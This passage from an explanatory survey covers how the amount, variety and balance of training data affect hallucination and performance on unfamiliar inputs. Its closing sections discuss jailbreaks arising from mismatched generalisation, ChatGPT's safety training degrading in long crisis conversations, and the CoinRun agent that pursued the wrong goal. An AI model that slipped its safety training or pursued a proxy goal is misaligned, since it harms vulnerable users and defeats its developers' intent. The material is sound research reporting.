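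The floor depends on calibration, and Kalai and colleagues explain why base models tend to be calibrated. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would lower its training loss, so training tends to remove the discrepancy. They reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model was well calibrated after the first stage of training and less so after reinforcement learning.

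The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors and that people ask about the same things the text discusses. The model would do worse if the text contained errors or if people asked more often about obscure people, and better if they asked more often about famous ones.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how hallucination varies with the share of training facts that appear only once. They used very simple language models that choose each item from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film facts (actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year) and varied how many appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The models also became less calibrated, which is one reason the hallucination rate could stay below the share of facts that appeared only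 once.

### Escaping the floor

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful one that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know". It gives that answer more often than the answer appears in its training text, so it isn't calibrated in their sense and the lower bound on errors doesn't apply to it. A developer can build such a system on top of a base model, though most common tests give no credit for "I don't know".

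Miao and Kearns made models less calibrated in a different way, by repeating some of the training examples. They trained four small language models on invented biographies. In one of them, T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by about 40% when 28% of the facts were singletons. The model's accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same as before the repetition, although it would have kept improving slowly with ordinary training. In two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%.

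Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether giving up calibration is enough. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements absent from its training data. A model that never innovates can't hallucinate in this framework, because the framework counts every training statement as true. In the other direction, they prove that a model that innovates at all will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of statements absent from the training data. For any δ between K/|U| and 1 (δ here is a chance of failure), the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

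hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δ|U|)).

If K is a thousandth of |U|, for example, there is at least a 90% chance that 99% or more of the model's new statements are false. Deliberate miscalibration can therefore help only if it makes the model more often repeat what it has read. Miao and Kearns think their method did this.

Das and Srivastava conclude that more training data alone cannot eliminate hallucination in a model that innovates. More data shrinks the missing mass, so the model can answer more questions from memory. But when it says something new, the statement is as likely to be false as before. They suggest that feedback on the model's outputs could reduce hallucination without stopping innovation.

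The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is roughly right for birthdays but wrong for spelling or arithmetic. Das and Srivastava tried a case less arbitrary than birthdays by training simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews. They counted any output that didn't read like a review as a hallucination. The hallucination rate closely followed the innovation rate, whether people or other language models judged the outputs. But these models choose each word based on at most the previous six, so they miss many patterns that a modern language model would learn.

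*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption for some of the unseen statements. It assumes that the training data make these statements plausible without settling whether they are true, and that each has a probability between a and b of being true. The expected ratio of true to false statements among the model's new statements of this kind then lies between a/(1 − a) and b/(1 − b). If each statement has a 50% probability of being true, the model makes one false statement for each discovery on average, and at 10% it makes nine.

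They also trained language models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties and changes to DNA sequences with specified effects. The correct answers dated from after the models' original training data ended. In two families of models, training sets with more singletons consistently led to more correct discoveries. A high share of singletons therefore suggests more errors in any subject, but more discoveries mainly in subjects with structure a model can learn.

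### The case for better learners

A small amount of training data doesn't by itself make a learner fragile. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares the roughly 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) used to train Meta's Llama-3 with the 100 million or so words that a 13-year-old may have encountered. Llama-3 had roughly 100,000 times as much data, yet few people would say that it copes better than a teenager with unfamiliar situations.

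A commenter on *the bitter lesson is wrong*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, applies this to alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The commenter argues that a sample-efficient learner, one that needs less data, can fill larger gaps between examples, so the examples can be further apart and still convey what people want. It should also be able to go further beyond the edge of its training data before it fails. The commenter therefore treats sample efficiency and robustness to unfamiliar inputs as the same property, which would make research on learning from less data safety research too. The commenter mentions AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself without outside examples, but concedes that the analogy is incomplete because AlphaZero doesn't have to stay aligned with anything.

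Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) also describes the weak sample efficiency and weak generalisation of today's AI as probably linked, since both make systems weak wherever data is scarce. It distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. The same learning algorithm can master both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess plays Go badly. Forethought expects AI systems to design algorithms that need no more examples of a job than a person does.

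Flapping Airplanes, a laboratory founded in 2025, is "devoted to solving the data efficiency problem", according to Sequoia Capital's *Flapping Airplanes*, an investor's page about the company. The motivation, according to another investor's page, GV's *Better Wings*, is that models trained on more data than a person perceives in a lifetime still lack the efficiency and robustness of human intelligence.

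This work also matters in practice because computing power for training is growing faster than the supply of text, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes. The paper finds that a shortage of distinct text hurts larger models more. Developers can reuse text to some extent. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites 2023 work in which up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text, after which the benefit fell quickly.

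*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined repeated passes over the data with larger models, stronger regularisation (penalties that discourage a model from fitting its data too closely) and averaging over several separately trained models. At 200 million tokens, the combination reached the same estimated best loss as the baseline with 5.17 times less data. A single model an eighth of the size kept 83% of the benefit of averaging. The methods also improved scores on downstream tests by 9%.

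These are large savings, but average loss is a poor measure of performance on rare inputs. Under Feldman's theory, regularisation that limits memorisation should reduce accuracy most on kinds of input with one or two training examples, which is a reason to check them separately.

In image recognition, data efficiency and better results on unfamiliar inputs have appeared together. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) trained image classifiers with language as an additional source of information. The gain in accuracy was larger with fewer training images. The method also improved results on images unlike the training set, including paintings and other artistic versions of familiar objects. This supports the objection, although the language supplied information that the images alone didn't.

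### What a better learner cannot fix

In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested whether three changes that improve a model's sample efficiency also improve its robustness. They used 14 language data sets covering inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), judging whether a review is positive, and finding the answer to a question in a passage. They called one model more sample-efficient than another if it needed fewer training examples for the task to reach the same accuracy on familiar data, and more robust if it did better on unfamiliar data when both were equally accurate on familiar data.

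| Change | Fewer examples needed? | More robust on average? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording the task as a natural-language prompt | Yes, when examples are few | Yes, when examples are few (not tested on question answering) |
| Larger model | Yes, on all three tasks | Only on reviews |
| More general text before training on the task | Yes, on all three tasks | On inference and reviews, but not on question answering |

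The benefit of prompts disappeared at about 1,000 training examples for inference and about 130 for reviews. The relationship reversed in one case, where models trained on single sentences from film reviews were tested on whole reviews and the larger models were less robust. They had improved on short texts but not on long ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that sample efficiency and robustness are different abilities, and that improving the first won't always improve the second. The result is enough to support that distinction, although the models are old and small by today's standards and newer ones may show a closer link.

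A better learner needs to see an arbitrary fact fewer times, but it always needs to see it at least once. A poor learner may need to read a birthday twenty times to remember it, and even a perfect one would need to read it once. If the inputs follow a pattern, a good learner may handle a kind of input it has never seen.

Recent models trained on little text show the same pattern. Participants in the BabyLM Challenge train language models on less than 100 million words, or less than 10 million in a stricter track (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports four models from the 100-million-word track. They scored 74–78% on a test of grammar but only 52–55% on a test of basic knowledge about the world. Guessing would give 50% on either test. The models had learned a good deal of grammar, which recurs in every sentence,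 and almost none of the world knowledge tested. The second test covers how the world works more than arbitrary facts, so some of the missing knowledge may be a pattern that a better learner could have found.

A model can also learn a wrong pattern, because a small training set may fit several rules equally well. Suppose a wrong rule gives the right output for all but one input in 1,000. With 500 examples, there is a 61% chance that the training set contains no exception to the rule. With 5,000 examples, the chance is under 1%. If the data contains no exception, the learner's built-in biases determine which rule it learns. A sample-efficient learner has strong biases that usually suit its task, but if they favour the wrong rule, it may learn that rule from fewer examples. (An agent can acquire a wrong goal in the same way.) A single exception in the training set may not correct the rule, since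 a learner that memorises singletons can store the exception and keep the rule.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) shows how varied training data helps. Its models could learn either an abstract rule or an association between particular symbols and particular roles. Models trained on 100 symbols whose roles never varied failed when the experimenters reversed those roles. With a larger vocabulary, the models handled the reversal well, however strong the association had been in training. The larger vocabulary made the training data more varied, so a small training set is a particular disadvantage when it also lacks variety.

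Less data can sometimes protect a model from learning a wrong rule. Liu and colleagues give the example of a dataset of sentence pairs in which the word "cat" happens to indicate that the two sentences contradict each other. A model that never sees "cat" in training can't learn this false clue. Seeing less of a problem at each step can also help. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares models that work on one subproblem at a time with models that reason in a single long text. With enough data, the single-text models catch up on familiar problems. They still do worse on unfamiliar ones, because seeing more of the problem can make a wrong rule simpler to describe than the right one.

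The claim that less data leads to more errors on unseen inputs applies when the learner and the source of the data stay the same. A smaller training set then leaves more arbitrary facts unknown and usually contains fewer examples that contradict wrong rules. A better learner with less data may well make fewer errors than a worse one with more.

When developers use a better learner to train on less data, the mix of errors can still change even if the average loss doesn't. Suppose a new method matches the old one's average loss with 5.17 times less data, and the developers cut the training set by that factor. In the Zipf example, going from 50,000 examples to about 9,700 would raise the missing mass from 17% to 31%. The new model would know fewer arbitrary facts, so it would have to do better on patterns to keep the same average loss. More of its errors would then be on facts it could only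 have learned by seeing them in training.

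## Experiments that vary the amount of training data

To test whether less data from the same source leads to more errors on unseen inputs, researchers can train one kind of model on samples of different sizes and score every version on the same shifted data. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) did this in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* for eight tasks with tabular data, which comes in rows and columns like a spreadsheet. Their training sets ranged from 10,000 to around ten million rows.

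### Eight tasks with up to ten million examples

Seven of the eight tasks test models on data from a later period than the training data. In one of them, models trained on flights from 2016 to 2022 predict whether flights in 2024 will leave more than 15 minutes late. In the eighth task, models rate how relevant a document is to a search query, and the test queries come from a separate collection with a different distribution. Rubachev and colleagues repeatedly doubled the size of the training set while keeping each test set the same. As a control, they also scored the models on held-out rows from the training period.

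More training data mostly helped on the shifted tests. The table shows some of the results for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees.

| Task | Measure | 10,000 examples | Largest training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Error (lower is better) | 1.616 | 1.407 |
| Cooking time | Error (lower is better) | 0.489 | 0.477 |
| Market movements | Error (lower is better) | 0.809 | 0.806 |
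| Flight delays | Average precision (higher is better) | 0.350 | 0.371 |
| Bank fraud | Average precision (higher is better) | 0.029 | 0.085 |

Average precision measures how well a model ranks the cases it should flag above the rest. Only about 0.5% of the test transactions were fraudulent, so a random ranking would score about 0.005. Extra data nearly tripled average precision on fraud and cut the weather error by 13%, but it hardly changed the market predictions, which mostly stopped improving at about a million examples.

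Rubachev and colleagues also fitted each curve with a falling power of the training-set size plus a constant for the error that more data can't remove. On seven of the eight tasks, using one exponent for both trees and neural networks fit almost as well as using separate exponents. Better methods had lower errors, but their errors did not fall much faster as the data grew. On the weather task the exponent is 0.184, so halving the removable part of the error takes about 43 times as much data. On bank fraud it is 0.337, so halving it takes about eight times as much.

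### When more data made shifted results worse

In 2021 Miller and colleagues named a common pattern "accuracy on the line". If you plot many models by their accuracy on familiar data and on shifted data, the points tend to lie near a rising line. Where this holds, a developer can choose the model with the best ordinary held-out score and expect it to be among the best under shift too. The pattern has exceptions. The speech recognisers of Ginjala and colleagues had nearly identical scores on familiar recordings and very different ones on new recordings. Rubachev and colleagues also cite two studies of lines that slope downwards. Teney and colleagues (2023) found such lines in real data sets, and Sanyal and colleagues (2025) showed that wrong labels and irrelevant features can produce them. In the second study, more training data improved accuracy on familiar inputs but lowered it on shifted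 ones.

Rubachev and colleagues found the same reversal in some of their tasks, and the reversal depended on how they selected the models. Developers usually use held-out data, called a validation set, to choose a model's settings, such as the size of a neural network, and to decide when to stop training. All the results in the table come from models selected using validation data that resembled the test data. For flight delays, the validation set was from 2023, the year before the test flights.

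When Rubachev and colleagues instead selected models on rows from the training period, the results changed little at small training sizes but began to differ from about a million examples. On weather, flight delays and cooking times, neural networks selected on old data kept improving on familiar rows while getting worse on shifted ones. LightGBM, another tree-based method, was less sensitive, usually gaining less from the extra data or getting slightly worse.

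A simplified calculation shows how more training data can do harm. Suppose a pattern changes the outcome by one unit in the training period and has no effect afterwards. A cautious learner with n examples estimates the effect as n/(n + k), where a larger k means more caution. If n = k, the estimate is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 in both periods. If n = 9k, the estimate is 0.9, so the squared error falls to 0.01 in the training period but rises to 0.81 afterwards. The later error rises because the model has learned an outdated pattern more thoroughly, not because of the missing mass, which more data from the same source can only lower.

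In this example, a developer will prefer a small k when selecting on old data and a large k when selecting on later data. Rubachev and colleagues found a similar pattern for network size when they trained 95,700 neural networks with between about 10,000 and 10 million parameters. On familiar tests, larger networks did better on almost all tasks, and their advantage grew with the training set. On shifted tests, networks with about 100,000 parameters usually did as well as networks of any other size. Selecting on old data therefore favours large networks, even though their extra capacity brought little or no consistent benefit under shift.

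A developer who has only old data gets no warning of this, because the held-out score keeps rising. A fairly small amount of newer data may prevent it. In a follow-up experiment with neural networks, validation sets of 5,000 rows worked about as well as sets of 40,000.

The same experiment tested in-context models for tabular data. These models have already learned, often from millions of artificial tables, how to make predictions from examples. A developer gives them the labelled rows as part of the input, and their parameters don't change. By default there is nothing to tune, so developers usually add the validation rows to the other examples.

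Rubachev and colleagues narrowed the training data to make the effect of shift clearer with less data. For weather, they trained only on rows from late spring, validated on June and tested on July. For flight delays, they trained only on March to December 2020, during the pandemic, and for cooking times, only on the oldest quarter of the data. The in-context model, TabPFN v3.5, improved a lot when given the newer rows, especially when it had few old ones. But on all three tasks, its results under shift got worse as the number of old rows grew. The neural network, which used the newer rows only for selection, was generally stable or improved.

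Dilution is a likely reason. If a developer adds 40,000 newer rows to 10,000 old ones, the newer rows make up 80% of the examples, but if there are 400,000 old ones, they make up only 9%. Nothing in the input marks the newer rows as a better guide to the test. However, the narrowed training data made this problem more likely. In the main experiment, recent in-context models often kept improving as they received more rows, in some cases up to about a million.

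### New places and repeated demonstrations

In the narrowed weather task, the extra rows added examples but no new seasons. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), which studies robots that learn household tasks by imitating people, varies the number of places in the data independently of the number of examples. The researchers collected over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots.

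Most experiments used two tasks, pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. For each task, people recorded up to 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, with a different bottle or mouse in each. The researchers trained robots on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these environment-object pairs and on varying shares of the demonstrations. They then tested the robots in eight new environments with new objects. Testers scored each step of the task and varied the order in which they ran the robots to limit bias.

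The gap between the actual score and a perfect score shrank roughly as a power of the number of pairs. More demonstrations per pair helped at first, but performance levelled off at about 50 per pair, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 pairs. In another experiment the researchers collected over 6,400 demonstrations from 16 environments with four objects each, and the benefit stopped at about 800 demonstrations, or 50 per environment. Extra objects in the same environment helped when there were few environments, but made almost no difference when there were 16.

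The researchers then used 32 pairs, with 50 demonstrations per pair, for these two tasks and two new ones, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Success rates in new environments ranged from 85% to 92.5%. For each of the new tasks, four people could collect the data in one afternoon.

Further progress could be slow. The researchers predict from the fitted curve that the mouse task would need 1,191 pairs to reach a score of 0.99, about 37 times as many as they had. They fitted the curve to only six points and did not test the prediction. Success also varied between environments, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points for pouring water, so the robot can do badly in some environments even when its average is high.

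The robots also needed more data than the number of demonstrations suggests. Their vision component, DINOv2, had already learned from a large collection of images. When the researchers trained the same component from scratch on the pouring demonstrations, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.03. The 32 environments were enough for a robot that could already recognise much of what a room may contain.

### Code models and altered images

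Extra examples also stopped helping in a study of models that write computer programs. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, started from 30,087 programming exercises with solutions. They altered 60% of the instructions with typing errors, synonyms and rewording, then fine-tuned (further trained) six existing models on between a quarter and three times the original number of examples. They tested the models on 161 programming problems, both in their original wording and with similar alterations.

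With a quarter or half of the data, accuracy on the original wording fell by 15–25% on average, and the share of correct answers lost to alterations rose by 20–40%. Doubling the data reduced that share by an average of 25–35% in four of the six models. Tripling it mostly brought no further benefit and sometimes slightly lowered accuracy, although one model kept improving. The test had only 161 problems, so the small declines could be due to chance.

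Liu and colleagues suggest that the largest sets contained too many redundant examples. This is plausible because there were only 30,087 original exercises, so sets two or three times as large presumably repeated them in different wordings and added few new problems.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 existing image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The researchers altered test images in six ways, including changing colours, laying geometric patterns over the picture, and using artistic versions of the objects. They measured the share of images that a model classified correctly before the alteration and wrongly after it. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a drop of 3.16 percentage points in this share.

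But models with more training data also tended to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues estimated the two effects together, a tenfold increase in data was associated with a drop of 0.46 points, compared with 12.5 points for a tenfold increase in model size. Over the whole range from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, the earlier estimate, which didn't account for model size, implies a drop of about 13.5 points, while the joint estimate implies a drop of about 2 points from the increase in data.

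These figures are weaker evidence than those from the other experiments, because Zimmerli and colleagues did not train the models themselves. The 36 models also differ in design, training method and data quality, and a statistical adjustment for size can't separate the effects of all these differences. Among models of the same design in the CLIP family, which learn from captioned images, those trained on more data were almost always more robust. But the largest DINOv2 model had the best result, an error share of 10.3%, after training on 142 million carefully selected images. Models from another family, trained on about 155 times as many images, nearly matched it. The study also left out attacks that use a model's internal calculations, so its results may not apply to attackers with access to those calculations.

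### Discarding data to help the worst-served group

Sagawa and colleagues (2020) and Idrissi and colleagues (2022) found that discarding training examples from over-represented groups could raise a model's accuracy on the group where it was least accurate.

A small example shows why this can work. Suppose a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds and is trained on 500 photographs of each. In 95% of the photographs of each type, the background matches the bird, so 25 waterbirds are on land and 25 landbirds are on water. The bird's shape is a better guide than the background when the background changes, but in one photograph in ten the shape is too unclear to use.

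A large neural network can fit all the labels by learning one of the two rules and memorising the photographs that rule gets wrong. Suppose training favours whichever solution needs less memorising. The table shows how many photographs the network would have to memorise with each rule.

| Training set | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 photographs | 50 | 100 |
| 25 photographs from each of the four groups | 50 | 10 |

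With the full set, the network learns the background rule and gets 95% of new photographs right if the proportions stay the same, but almost none of the waterbirds on land. With the smaller, balanced set, made by discarding 900 photographs, it learns the shape rule and gets about 90% right in every group, including waterbirds on land.

Ten times as many photographs in the original proportions would not help, because the network would have to memorise 500 of them with the background rule and 1,000 with the shape rule. Adding 450 photographs to each of the two small groups would help. The network would then have to memorise 950 of its 1,900 photographs with the background rule, but only 190 with the shape rule. So discarding photographs helps because it changes the proportions, and having fewer examples is a disadvantage.

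Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, describe how an ordinary classifier comes to rely on such a shortcut during training. Once it can use the background to label most examples correctly and with confidence, the loss on those examples is close to zero, and they cause almost no further change in the model. The model therefore learns little about shape from them and overfits to the few exceptions. In a classifier of toxic comments, Li and colleagues measured the influence of the majority examples on training and found that it quickly vanished.

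They also varied the size of the training set, using the same kind of artificial data as Sagawa and colleagues and Idrissi and colleagues. A misleading clue was right for 90% of the examples, a true feature was reliable enough to classify them all, and about a thousand other features were pure noise. An ordinary classifier gave the misleading clue considerable weight until it had thousands of examples. More data helped here even though the proportions stayed the same. Unlike the bird's shape in the example above, the true feature was more reliable than the clue, so the classifier favoured it once the sample was large enough.

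Later results make discarding look less like a general solution. Li and colleagues tested a related method, which gives each class equal weight, on five standard data sets, without assuming that developers know which clue is misleading. On photographs of faces, where the task is to recognise blond hair and blond men are rare, accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 50.5% to 68.9%. It rose from 53.3% to 58.1% on the toxic comments, and stayed the same or fell slightly on the other three data sets, including Waterbirds, which resembles the bird example. Having equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds does not balance the backgrounds they appear against, so a developer has to know the groups to balance them.

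Li and colleagues got better results by keeping all the data and changing the learner. They used generative classifiers, which learn what examples of each class look like and assign a new example to the class it fits best. On Waterbirds, such a classifier therefore has to learn about the bird as well as the background. The lowest accuracy on any group rose from 32.2% to 79.4% on Waterbirds, and from 53.3% to 61.4% on the toxic comments. On the comments, however, ordinary accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%, which is another exception to accuracy on the line. Generative classifiers also did worse than ordinary ones on the artificial data when Li and colleagues made the true feature noisier, and generative image classifiers are too slow for most practical uses.

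### Count, variety and balance

A training set can therefore improve in count, variety or balance, which the phrase "more data" does not distinguish. Count is the number of examples, which is n in the formula for the expected unseen share in use, Σ q(1 − p)^n. Variety is the number of kinds of input that the source can produce, which are the kinds with p above zero. Balance is how the examples are divided among those kinds, which is given by the values of p.

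If one input in 100,000 is of a certain kind, a training set of 100,000 examples has a 37% chance of including none of that kind. The chance falls to 14% if a developer doubles the number of examples, or keeps the number the same and makes the kind twice as common. Neither change helps if the source never produces that kind, in which case the developer needs a more varied source.

The number of training examples and their balance are interchangeable in this calculation, but in the bird example only balance changed which rule the network learned. The number of examples can also be misleading when they are not independent, as with the frames of a driving video. A hundred demonstrations in one kitchen are closer to one example than to a hundred for predicting how a robot will do in other kitchens.

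Improving the balance of training data from a limited source can help less on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, trained neural networks to predict how simulated physical systems, such as waves and fluids, change over time. They kept the number of training examples fixed and varied the proportions of the same three types of case, which ranged from slow changes with simple starting conditions to fast changes with complex ones. Moving from a mostly simple mixture to a mostly complex one reduced the average error on familiar types by 7%, from 0.240 to 0.224. On systems that changed faster or more slowly than any in training, it reduced the error by only 3%, from 0.436 to 0.424.

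The averages also don't show that the error rose on some cases. Compared with an even mixture, the mostly complex one lowered the error by up to 9.5% on some cases with fast changes but raised it by up to 8% on some with slow changes and simple starts. Chu and colleagues emphasise that the ratio of the error on unfamiliar speeds to the error on familiar cases rose from an average of 4.3 to 5.0. Both errors fell, but the error on familiar cases fell by a larger proportion, so the ratio makes the complex mixture look worse than it was. Still, the error on unfamiliar speeds stayed high under every mixture of the three types, none of which included those speeds.

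## Safe behaviour learned from few examples

The experiments described so far each varied a single training set, but a language model learns from at least two. In pretraining, the first stage, developers train the model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which gives it most of its skills. They then train it on a much smaller set of examples of how an assistant should behave, including when to refuse a request or direct someone to sources of help.

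Pretraining covers a wider range of inputs than safety training, so a model may be able to carry out a request without having learned to refuse it. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt named this problem "mismatched generalization" in *Jailbroken* (2023). They distinguished it from competing objectives, where a model has learned to be both helpful and safe and the two aims conflict.

### Skills without matching safety examples

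In the Zipf example with 50,000 kinds of input, suppose a model has 500,000 examples from which to learn skills and 5,000 from which to learn safe conduct, all drawn at random from the same distribution. Kinds without a skill example make up 2.4% of inputs, and kinds without a safety example make up 37%. On about 35% of inputs, the model has an example of how to do the task but none of how to do it safely. With only 50,000 skill examples the figure would be roughly 20%, so adding skill data widens the gap between skill and safety unless the safety set grows too. A model that has learned only the skill can do more damage than one that has learned neither, which is often too clumsy to do much.

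In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models on 550 billion tokens before teaching them to act as assistants. The assistant training used 2.15 million example conversations, of which 150,000 concerned safety. If the safety conversations were of average length, they supplied about one token for every 2,000 tokens of earlier text. (A later stage used 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, including 26,000 about safety.) Most of the safety examples dealt with misuse, such as toxic language and requests for dangerous information. They had little to do with deception or power-seeking by the model itself.

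These counts exaggerate the problem if the model can infer safe behaviour from a pattern, as it can with spelling. A model that has learned to refuse a dangerous request in English may well refuse it in Welsh, even if it has never seen a refusal in Welsh. But it may have learned something narrower, such as refusing when certain English words appear, in which case it would understand the request in Welsh but not refuse it. The number of safety examples doesn't show which of these the model has learned, so developers have to test it.

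Long conversations can create the same gap, but it is harder to notice. A conversation of two hundred messages may be unlike anything in the safety examples, even if each message is of a familiar kind.

### ChatGPT in long conversations

In August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged a weakness of this sort in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). It wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in "common, short exchanges" and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

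As a second layer of protection, OpenAI uses classifiers, separate programs that check the model's responses and block those that break the company's rules. The classifiers also missed some responses, usually because they rated the content as less serious than it was.

OpenAI did not say why the training degrades. A shortage of long conversations among the safety examples would produce this pattern. The conversation itself could also produce it, because each reply from a language model depends on all the text before it, and a hundred earlier replies in a warm, agreeable tone may influence the next one more than the safety training does. Training on long conversations could help in either case, so an improvement afterwards wouldn't reveal the cause.

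Random sampling would supply few conversations in which a user may be suicidal. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A random sample of 10,000 messages would include about five, and fewer still from late in a long conversation. But OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so the same share would be about 1.35 million people a week.

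A week after the August statement, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would introduce parental controls and send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. By October it had retrained the default model with help from more than 170 clinicians. On over 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new version of GPT-5 gave the desired kind of response 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version.

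OpenAI built a separate test for long conversations, using realistic scenarios chosen because the model was likely to fail on them, and reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. The test sets differ, so the result doesn't show that the models did better in long conversations than in short ones. The standard is also somewhat uncertain, because clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

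In May 2026 OpenAI described training its models for a harder case, in which something the user wrote much earlier changes the meaning of a harmless-looking request. The models now also write "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry serious warning signs from one conversation to another for a limited time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the default model's safe responses improved by 39% and 52% respectively.

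OpenAI gave no absolute rates for these tests, but if the rate of safe responses rose by half, it can't have been above 67% before, since it can't exceed 100% afterwards. That is far below the 95% reported seven months earlier for a different set of long conversations. Both sets consisted of hard cases, and everyday failure rates are presumably much lower. Still, a model can do well on one kind of long conversation and badly on another, so a good result on one set doesn't show that the model is safe in long conversations generally.

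### The coin at the end of the level

A large training set can also teach the wrong rule if it never varies the thing that matters. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) gives the standard example. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards for good results, to train an agent to play CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. The agent earned its reward by collecting a coin, which always lay at the far end of the level.

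When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies skilfully, but it often went past the coin and ran to the end. They called this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's abilities carried over to the new levels but its intended goal did not. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the coin experiment as a famous case of a model producing the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

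The agent saw thousands of examples of how to get past different obstacles, but the coin was always in the same position, so it had in effect only one example of where the coin could be. The same mismatch exists between a language model's skills and its safe conduct, though here it came from a single training set. More levels of the same design would have made the agent better at getting past obstacles without correcting its goal, much as repeated demonstrations in one kitchen did little for robots in other kitchens.

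Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly, and tested them all on levels where it was always placed randomly. They counted runs in which the agent reached the end without the coin separately from runs in which it died or got stuck. As the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin rose, agents reached the end without the coin less often.

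The share of levels with a randomly placed coin matters because it determines how much reward an agent loses by following the wrong rule. If every coin is at the end, "run to the end" and "get the coin" earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the second. Suppose the coin is placed randomly in 2% of levels, and an agent that runs to the end picks it up in half of those. It then earns 1% less than an agent that always gets the coin. Over 100,000 attempts, that is 1,000 lost rewards, which is enough for the agent to learn from.

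Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe a theory of when a learner will settle on the wrong rule even though the data contain exceptions to it. They use results by the statistician Sumio Watanabe about Bayesian learners, which give each possible solution a probability and update it as data arrive. For a simple wrong rule W and a more complex right rule R, after n examples,

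log(probability of W / probability of R) ≈ (λ_R − λ_W) × log n − n × (L_W − L_R).

L is a rule's average loss, and λ measures its complexity. The first term favours the simpler rule and grows slowly with n, the number of training examples, while the second favours the more accurate rule and grows in proportion to n. The simpler rule can therefore be favoured when the training set is small, and the more accurate one when it is larger.

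Suppose the complexities differ by 5 and the wrong rule's average loss is 0.01 higher, because one example in 100 is an exception on which it loses one extra unit. The right rule overtakes the wrong one at about 4,200 examples. If exceptions are ten times as common and nothing else changes, it does so at about 280, a fifteenth as many. If there are no exceptions, as in the original CoinRun levels, L_W equals L_R and only the first term remains. More data then makes the learner slightly more confident in the wrong rule.

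The formula is an approximation for large n. It describes an ideal learner that predicts data, whereas the CoinRun agent learned from reward. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues treat the link to ordinary neural network training as a hypothesis with some experimental support. On that basis, they warn that a data set that specifies the right behaviour perfectly may still produce a simpler, misaligned model.

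### Putting good conduct into the training data

One remedy for failures like the one in CoinRun is to vary whatever the training data held fixed. *Training on aligned data mostly solves alignment*, a blog post, applies this idea to alignment in general. It proposes that the right data set can solve any single alignment problem, that enough diversity brings the learned rule close to the ideal one, and that developers can patch the remaining failures with new data. The post acknowledges that the cost may be prohibitive for some purposes and leaves open whether the approach would work for extremely capable models.

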